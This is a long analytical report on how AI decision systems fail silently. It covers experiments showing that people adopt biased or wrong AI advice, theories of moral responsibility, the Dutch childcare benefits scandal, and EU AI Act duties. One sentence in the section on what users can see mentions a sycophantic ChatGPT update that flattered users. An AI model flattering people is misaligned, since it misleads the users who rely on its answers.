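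Some participants may have seen the pattern without realising that it mattered, since few people outside the field know that a model can learn such a shortcut. The question was about how the system treated people, so we cannot tell from the answers who overlooked the pattern and who saw it but did not understand its effect. Either way, showing lay users the training data is a poor way to warn them.

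Judging a system by its mistakes works reasonably well when the system labels facial expressions, because anyone can see that a smiling person is not sad. It works much less well for fraud scores, because the operator cannot tell that a score is wrong by looking at it.

The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Being in the affected group helped people notice an insulting portrayal of that group, but it seems to have helped less when the group was missing from the data, which can also make a system fail.

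### Choosing between equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured what people did with biased advice. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 jobs, half well paid and half badly paid. Participants had four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four good résumés were about equally strong. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

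Each participant made one choice without AI and three with simulated recommendations. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates:

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
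| White candidates about 75% of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates about 75% of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly when its advice was moderately biased, but resisted slightly when the bias was extreme.

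This is strong evidence that an AI's bias can pass through a human reviewer, but weaker evidence that people accept bad advice, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Someone who cannot choose between four good résumés loses nothing by letting the AI decide. Each choice can be defensible on its own, and the discrimination appears only when all the choices are combined, which no participant saw.

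Even people who later rated the AI's recommendations as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates than when there was no AI. Some of them seem to have deferred to advice they thought was poor, although a low rating does not prove that a person had noticed the racial pattern.

Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, extreme recommendations that matched common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 points on average, while equally extreme ones that went against the stereotypes changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar biases are easier to spot. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations when they noticed bias in them. If this holds more widely, much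 of people's reliance on biased recommendations comes from not noticing the bias.

Most of the participants were not recruiters, but professionals may do no better at telling fair advice from unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission group that presented the study, wrote in an early account that they "largely ignored AI advice". The two findings are compatible, because people can ignore good and bad advice equally often. The findings also suggest that professionals with their own views about candidates may not copy an AI as closely as the volunteers did. Ignoring the AI did not make the decisions fair, since the professionals had biases of their own. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later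 reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

### Telling users when a case is unfamiliar

A system could warn people about a distribution shift that they cannot detect themselves. Ventura and colleagues tested this idea with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A second score, for reliability, showed how closely the case resembled the model's training data. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, so the model rated melanoma as very likely in an image that bore little resemblance to its training data.

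Before they started, participants received one of five introductions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw examples of confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each and learned the model's limitations, such as that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change its answer. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers checked calibration, meaning how closely these ratings matched the AI's actual performance.

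Only the introduction with limitations reliably affected these case-by-case ratings, compared with the group that saw no examples. Surprisingly, it raised average trust from 67 to 73 out of 100. Its effect on calibration was significant for three of six performance measures when participants rated trust, and for four of six when they estimated accuracy. The group given this introduction had also seen examples, and its trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the three groups that saw only examples. The result may therefore be due as much to the amount of information as to the warning.

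Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. A person who uses a skin-cancer app at home similarly gets little feedback on whether its predictions are right.

The set of 15 cases a person saw affected calibration much more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people picked up on the quality of the predictions, but the same effect could also appear if nobody noticed anything. If everyone always answered 70%, people whose set was 70% correct would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose set was 50% correct would be off by 20 points. The best test of whether a reliability score helps would be how people reacted when the two scores conflicted, but the researchers leave that for later work.

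### When experts get faulty advice

Clinicians should be better at catching an AI's errors because they can compare its answer with what they know about the patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

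Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. On these figures, clinicians would do better without an AI that was that biased for more than about one patient in five.

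*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles using a model that works well at first and then gets worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

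Other studies also found that people with more experience were less affected by wrong AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that such advice lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, misleading advice affected medical students most and, on average, did not mislead doctors with at least 11 years' experience.

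The physicians in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues had practised for 13 years on average, yet they made the same mistakes as internet users, probably because they knew nothing about the invented disease. Experience protects people when it lets them judge the case without the AI, as a radiologist can with a mammogram. A caseworker who receives a fraud score before any investigation can't judge the case independently, however long they have done the job. In the résumé experiment, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

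### Explanations, warnings and training

Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their models' answers so that clinicians can catch mistakes. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. When the model was biased, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points among clinicians who saw the heatmap and by 11.3 among those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, and the results are consistent with anything from a small harm to a benefit of up to 7 points.

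Some of the heatmaps showed signs of the problem. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. But to catch the error, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area showed, work out that the model was using it to detect age, and then distrust the diagnosis. Explanations may not add much even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

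General warnings have a similar weakness, because they do not identify which answers are wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* says the trial took place in Pakistan. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm. Still,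 a legal duty to teach staff about AI would not by itself ensure that they catch its errors.

A warning about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases, three of them with seriously flawed advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

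The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they were all trained on similar biased records, they might rate the same wrong answer as correct, and a green light would make that answer more convincing.

Wilson and colleagues tested a different kind of preparation by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status, and employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first appeared to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs. The order had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the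 individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may come simply from reminding them to think about race.

Employers can also choose when people see the AI's advice. Ventura and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI if they had to commit to their own answer first. Committing first gives people an answer to compare with the AI's, but it helps only if they know enough to form a view.

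With all these remedies, operators have to make up for a fault that somebody else built into the system. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the résumé study, supports teaching people about AI but said she did not want to put all the responsibility on users, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

### From simulated tasks to real work

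Errors were unusually common in these experiments. In the mammography test, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the traffic-light trial half the cases had planted errors. People using a good system at work may see far fewer mistakes, which could make them less watchful. A poor system may make so many mistakes that people stop paying attention. Most of the sepsis alarms in Michigan were false, so the greater danger there may have been that nurses would ignore a correct one.

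Real staff can often get information that participants in experiments cannot. A doctor can order another test, ask a colleague or see how the patient is the next morning, and a recruiter can interview a candidate. Staff also have more to lose from a mistake than someone paid a few pounds for an online task. But they have more cases, more interruptions and managers who may expect them to follow the system. The experiments cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

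Tests that use prepared images also miss errors caused by the way an operator performs the scan. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test in which 20 operators performed ultrasound scans on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan, because the angle and pressure of the probe change the image. An operator could therefore cause the AI's mistakes without knowing it, although five patients are too few to give a reliable range.

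The same review recommends that clinics record the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision. If a clinic also follows up the outcomes, it can count how often the AI led someone to abandon a correct answer and how often it helped someone correct a wrong one. Few of the experiments can provide these counts for real work, but a deployer could collect them from its own staff.

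### What users and affected people can see

People affected by a decision can often recognise that it is wrong without knowing any statistics, because they know facts about their own case that the operator and developer do not. A parent accused of benefit fraud knows whether they lied on the form. The international students accused of cheating on the basis of voice-recognition software knew whether they had taken their own English tests.

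Ordinary use has also exposed a fault that a developer's tests missed. When OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT, people could see the flattery in individual answers, just as participants in the face experiments could see that a smile had been misread.

People can recognise an error in their own case much more easily than a pattern across many cases. A parent who knows that an accusation is false may think it was an isolated mistake, and cannot compare it with thousands of other families' cases. Complaints also reveal some errors more readily than others. People who are wrongly accused have a reason to object, but patients whom the care-management algorithm passed over had probably never heard of the programme they were missing, and job applicants may not know that software rejected them.

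Bajaj's collection of silent failures does not show how often users were the first to find a fault. Deployers can still learn more from complaints by reviewing them together. If 30 caseworkers each hear from one migrant who says a fraud flag was wrong, none has much reason to suspect the model. But a manager who reads all 30 complaints has reason to compare the model's error rates for migrants and other applicants.

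## Who is responsible when the operator could not have known

Suppose a hospital's risk score stays low for a patient who is developing sepsis. The nurse sees no alarm and attends to someone else, and the patient dies. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* distinguishes causal, role and moral responsibility. The nurse's choice helped cause the death, and looking after the patient was part of the nurse's role. Neither fact settles whether the nurse deserves blame, which is a question of moral responsibility.

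### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a person must be free to choose between suitable alternatives (the control condition) and must know "the particular facts surrounding his action" (the knowledge condition).

Operators can often overrule a model's score, but this gives them little control if they cannot tell which scores are wrong. A nurse can examine a patient who has set off no alarm, and a caseworker can clear a family that a model has flagged, but they may not know when they should.

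Each of the three failures can prevent an operator from meeting the knowledge condition. After a distribution shift, a nurse who has found a score reliable for two years has good reason to trust it, even though it is no longer reliable. With a bad proxy, the operator misunderstands what the score means, like a doctor who reads predicted cost as predicted illness. With algorithmic bias, a recruiter may find nothing wrong in any single decision, because the unfairness appears only in the totals. In experiments, even doctors with AI training have missed faults.

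An operator can meet the knowledge condition without understanding the model. Not knowing how the model works is a poor excuse for a radiologist who could have seen its mistake on the mammogram, but a much better one for a caseworker who has only a fraud score and an application form that looks in order.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do. Someone who uses such a machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because candles are not supposed to explode.

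This arrangement does not work for machines that keep learning during use, because nobody can specify in advance what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building. One day an executive waits half an hour for it and misses an important meeting. The operator did not tell the lift to make anyone wait, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame.

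Human supervision will not always close the gap. Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, which is to serve places without experts. Welfare offices are in a similar position when they use a fraud score because staff cannot tell from the forms who is lying.

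Matthias's argument only partly fits the failures in this report. Epic's sepsis model did not change itself while in use. Its developer could not foresee every hospital's patients, but it could foresee that hospitals differ and tell customers to test for such differences. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is close to the main point when a system fails silently.

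Matthias also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not settle who is responsible for one that doesn't. That is fair for a single error, but many of the failures here are changes in a rate, such as a fall in the share of alarms that are correct. An organisation can measure and control a rate even if nobody can predict the next mistake.

### Many hands, and the nearest human

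Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people each had a little control. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, calls this the problem of many hands. Suppose a laboratory changes its units, the IT department forgets to tell the team that runs a risk score, the vendor never built a check for such changes, and a manager has cancelled the monthly review to save money. Each lapse is small and ordinary, and each person can blame the others.

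Nissenbaum lists three more barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Blaming the computer is no more useful when it runs AI. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work in AI, argues that an AI system cannot bear moral responsibility because it has no consciousness and cannot learn from punishment, and that better engineering will not change this.

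In Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues' *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2023), 26 people from AI research, law and policy described how spreading the work across many people makes accountability harder. Users without deep knowledge of a system end up unable to challenge it when it affects their lives.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that even when many people contributed to a failure, blame often falls on the nearest operator, who had limited control. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

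Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

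In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released a dose but reported that it had not, so the technician gave another. The technicians could learn of the overdose only from patients who felt pain. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish thinks timing helped the technicians avoid it, because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already looked into the causes.

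People could blame a silent failure on either the model or the staff using it. An audit of thousands of cases points to the model as the cause. But when one patient dies, an inquiry is likely to start with the staff on duty, and an unanswered alarm looks like a nurse's mistake even if most alarms on that ward are false.

Rules can also assign responsibility in advance. According to Elish, regulators count an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be found at fault. A contract that makes the clinician responsible for every decision could likewise leave only the clinician at fault when a risk score is wrong.

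### Several gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who discuss "the" gap are mixing up several problems, some of which also arise with systems that do not learn. Applied to a welfare office, their four gaps might look like this:

| Gap | What could happen at a welfare office |
|---|---|
| Culpability | A family suffers a wrongful investigation, but nobody involved deserves blame |
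| Moral accountability | A caseworker cannot explain their own decision to the family |
| Public accountability | The office cannot explain its policy to citizens or parliament |
| Active responsibility | The analysts do not think that preventing harm to families is part of their job |

The third gap can occur even when the software is simple. Caseworkers used to have a good deal of discretion, and citizens could argue with them in person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite work by Zouridis and colleagues, which found that digital systems move this discretion to programmers and data analysts. The public rarely sees what these people do, and some of them work for private companies.

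Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An explanation and a quick correction might have helped him more than finding someone to punish.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as "a dynamic and flexible process" that can cover new technologies. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this view to the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Those practices include demanding an answer as well as blaming, and we can demand an answer from a tax office even if no official foresaw the harm.

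Tigard is right that responsibility involves more than blame. But our practices of holding people responsible can be unfair, as they arguably were at Three Mile Island, and a theory that starts from those practices has to explain how they can be unfair. Oimann and Tollon give the usual reply that a response such as blame must also be fitting. But whether it is fitting to blame a nurse seems to depend largely on what the nurse could have known, so this reply reintroduces the knowledge condition.

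Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the family an explanation. When an AI system causes harm, engineers, testers, regulators and users may all owe an explanation. The nurse in the opening example would owe the patient's family an honest account without deserving blame. This seems right, but it does not refute Matthias's claim about blame. It also does not settle whom the family should ask first, and Kiener accepts that so much responsibility is hard to handle in practice.

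Other sceptics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but deny that this is new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society can accept this if it has made the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. For the failures in this report, one reasonable precaution is to test a model on local patients before relying on it, which hospitals know how to do.

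### When not knowing is a fault

A driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame for not knowing that they are worn. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Oimann and Tollon describe Johannes Himmelreich's related argument that a commander who cannot control whether an autonomous weapon causes a particular harm can still control the risk of it. Similarly, a hospital cannot know which patients its sepsis alarm will miss, but it can choose whether to use an alarm whose miss rate it does not know.

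A deployer is most to blame for its ignorance when it had reason to ask, could have found out with reasonable effort, and would then have had to act differently.

An operator's reason to question a model can grow over time. In 2016, a hospital that judged a care-management algorithm by how well it predicted cost was following common practice. It could have asked why cost was the right target, but few people were asking. Obermeyer and colleagues published their study in 2019. A hospital that has kept using a cost model since then without asking what the model predicts has a much weaker excuse.

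A deployer's responsibility depends partly on which tests it can run. A small hospital may never have enough patients to compare how many cases a model misses in each group, and it is not at fault for that. It can still question the vendor, read published tests or decline to buy. Declining can also do harm, because the existing process may be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. A deployer that honestly compared a model with its existing process, and kept checking, may be blameless even if the model later fails.

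The last condition concerns whether the ignorance made a difference. Suppose a hospital skipped a test in March that the model would have passed, and a new laboratory machine spoiled the model's data in April. Skipping the test was careless, but it did not cause the harm.

Responsibility usually lies with the organisation that deployed the system, because a nurse did not choose the product and cannot test it or switch it off. Operators are also responsible if they notice something wrong and have a safe, easy way to report it, but keep quiet. So is a doctor who consults a chatbot on their own initiative, because that doctor both chose the tool and used it. A nurse who reports a problem and hears nothing back has done what they could, and whoever received the report is then responsible.

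Blaming "the hospital" can bring back the problem of many hands, since a hospital acts only through its staff. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by naming one person who must approve each model and giving that person the authority and budget to test it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit to check. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, and gave each application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand but, according to Amnesty International, received no information about why a score was high.

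A caseworker therefore could not know that being foreign had helped to put a family on the list. If they found nothing wrong in the file, they also could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or they had missed something.

This excuses much less than it may seem to, because the model only selected people for checks, and it was officials' later decisions that ruined families. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a minor error such as a missing signature. Caseworkers could see that this was harsh without understanding statistics. In their defence, they were applying the law as their superiors read it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

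Senior officials had less excuse. In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of the same group. Both warnings concerned the hardship that could follow a check, not the risk model. But the authority had itself chosen to use nationality in the model, so it could hardly claim to have had no way of knowing about it.

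Most of the wrongly accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The minister responsible for benefits resigned in December 2019. The whole government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The state promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case.

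Politicians and institutions were held to account for the scandal, though late, and no official was tried for it in a criminal court. The case resembles Nissenbaum's problem of many hands more than Matthias's responsibility gap, because people inside the government knew what was happening and had the power to stop it.

### One fault, three parties

Epic built the first version of its sepsis alarm, hospitals bought it and nurses answered it, so the parties are easier to tell apart in this case. The alarm's scores may have depended partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics. The duties in the table are moral ones that come with each role.

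| | Information held | Power to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic (developer) | How it had defined sepsis, and which inputs the model used | Change the definition, as it did for version 2, and warn customers | Describe accurately what the score predicts |
| Hospital (deployer) | The times of its own alerts, treatments and diagnoses | Test the alarm, change the threshold or switch it off | Check that the alarm helps its own patients |
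| Nurse (operator) | The patient's condition, and the alerts the nurse had answered | Examine the patient and report odd alerts | Care for the patient and pass on what they notice |

Epic knew that antibiotics were an input, but a nurse might not have known. A hospital could have found the link between treatment and alerts in its own records, as researchers in Michigan eventually did.

When Epic released the alarm in 2018, a hospital could reasonably have given some weight to the company's figures, though it still had reason to test them. The first Michigan study appeared in 2021, and reading it took far less work than repeating it. Many organisations were still using version 1 in 2025, and some may have tested it and found it useful. If an organisation had never tested it by then, the organisation, rather than its nurses, was responsible for not knowing how well it worked.

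### What training can and cannot cure

Some ignorance is a lack of skill or general knowledge. A nurse may think that a score of 93 means a 93% chance of deterioration, or that a silent alarm rules out sepsis. An hour of training could correct both mistakes. If the employer has provided that training and enough time to apply it, a nurse who ignores it may share the blame.

Training does not solve the problem of secrecy. A course in statistics would not have told a Dutch caseworker that nationality was an input, or shown people in Idaho how a formula that the state called a trade secret had cut their assistance. Whoever holds the information has to release it. An employer that offers training instead may make matters worse, because it can later use the training certificate to argue that the operator should have known, and so shift the blame to them.

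In other cases nobody has the information. For example, nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Only the organisation can order the random checks or follow-up studies that would provide some of the missing outcomes. If it could reasonably have done so and chose not to, it is to blame for not knowing.

Sometimes even a careful organisation cannot discover a model's failure in time. In the first weeks of a new epidemic, a risk score might start to fail before there are enough outcomes to show it. The developer, hospital and nurse might all have done their jobs, which would leave the responsibility gap Matthias describes. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for example through insurance. The gap might last a few weeks for a model that predicts deterioration within a day, but it could last for years for one that predicts cancer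 within five years.

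## What the law requires of those who deploy and operate AI

Laws can strengthen any moral duty a hospital has to test its sepsis alarm, by giving the hospital access to the developer's records and making it liable to fines if it skips the test. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act, which has separate duties for developers (which it calls providers) and deployers. The United States has no general AI law of this kind. Its rules come from health regulation, individual states such as Colorado, and court cases under older anti-discrimination laws.

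### When the European duties begin

The AI Act sets its most demanding duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. The rest are AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices.

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of them start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products start on 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, no hospital or employer has to comply yet with Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26, which matter most for silent failures.

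One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. The exemption applies to the model as a product, so a company that sells one employer a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same design to others. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline. The exemption is poorly suited to distribution shift, which can ruin a model's accuracy without any change to its design.

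### What developers have to do

The Act requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what their training and test data "are supposed to measure and represent", according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. This requirement is closely related to the fault in the care-management algorithm, whose developer used cost to represent patients' need for care. The data must also be relevant to the system's intended purpose, and a passage of the Act's preamble published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya applies that requirement to labels too.

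A developer in the same position would struggle to defend a cost label if it sold the score as a measure of need. If it said the score was meant to predict cost, the label would be relevant, and the hospital would at least know what it was buying. But Article 10 does not explicitly require the developer to compare the label with a better measure of the goal. The developer's technical documentation also goes to regulators and certification bodies, so a hospital might never see the assumption behind the label.

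Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for bias that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against it. It puts special emphasis on systems whose outputs affect their later inputs, as when a welfare office investigates one group more and so finds more mistakes in that group. It does not specify how to measure fairness or how to group the decisions. A hiring vendor that pooled the applicants of all its clients could argue that it had examined its data for bias, even if some of its models disadvantaged Black applicants.

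The data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A developer with only American intensive-care records would have had a reason to look at records from Berlin before selling a sepsis model there. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their products after sale, which is the developer's duty most likely to expose a shift over time. The 2026 amendment removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan, so the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

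Deployers get their information mainly from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for particular groups and describe the inputs or the training data.

For the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm, such instructions could have told hospitals that antibiotic orders were an input and that the labels came from billing records. But Epic would have been the first to judge whether including these facts was appropriate. Hospitals would also have needed to check which definition of sepsis the accuracy figures used, because the AUROC depends on that definition. The instructions also cannot give a hospital's own error rates, which nobody knows until the hospital has tried the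 system.

Developers also have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the design to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system.

These abilities help overseers catch a mistake that is visible in a single case, but not one that shows only across many cases. A developer could make such patterns easier to notice by building in a running count of alerts and outcomes, so that a ward could see whether its alerts were becoming less accurate. Article 14 is worded broadly enough to support such a feature but does not mention one.

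### What deployers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. In the Toronto trial, where new ultrasound images arrived in a different file format, this duty would have given the hospital a reason to check the files before relying on the model.

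Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how much they monitor depends on what the developer writes. If the instructions require a hospital to compare alerts with outcomes every three months, the hospital has to do so and would probably detect a large shift. If they cover only error messages and downtime, the hospital could comply without noticing that the model was failing. Neither check would expose a bad proxy unless the instructions also named a better measure of the goal. A comparison of overall results would also miss differences in error rates between groups.

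A deployer that has reason to think a system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk must inform the developer and the regulator and stop using it. An organisation that never tests its system may never find a reason to think so. A published study, such as the 2021 test of Epic's alarm in Michigan, might provide that reason, but Article 26 does not require deployers to follow the research.

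Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A bank that deleted its logs after six months would lose many predictions before it knew which borrowers had defaulted, and would struggle to defend that period as suitable. The logs might not include the outcomes, in which case the bank would have to match them with its repayment records.

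Deployers of stand-alone systems will have to tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. A job applicant who knows that software was involved can ask about it, which may reveal some errors.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to developers and deployers of all AI systems. From February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they do not have to "guarantee any specific level" for any individual. The European Union gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

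Article 26's stricter requirement that overseers be competent will apply to high-risk systems once the main duties start. The change to Article 4 probably matters little for silent failures, because training alone can do little to expose them.

### Permission to use sensitive data

To compare error rates by ethnicity, an organisation needs to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive data, like health and religion, and generally forbids organisations to process it without a specific legal basis. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the legal basis that Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally provided, which covered only developers of high-risk systems.

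The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the developers of other AI systems. A hospital or employer can therefore now use sensitive data to test a model it has bought, if the test is strictly necessary and meets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes, and limits who has access.
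- No other party receives the data or can access it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

Sex, age and nationality are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so Amsterdam could have compared wrongful flags by nationality under the ordinary rules, without relying on this article.

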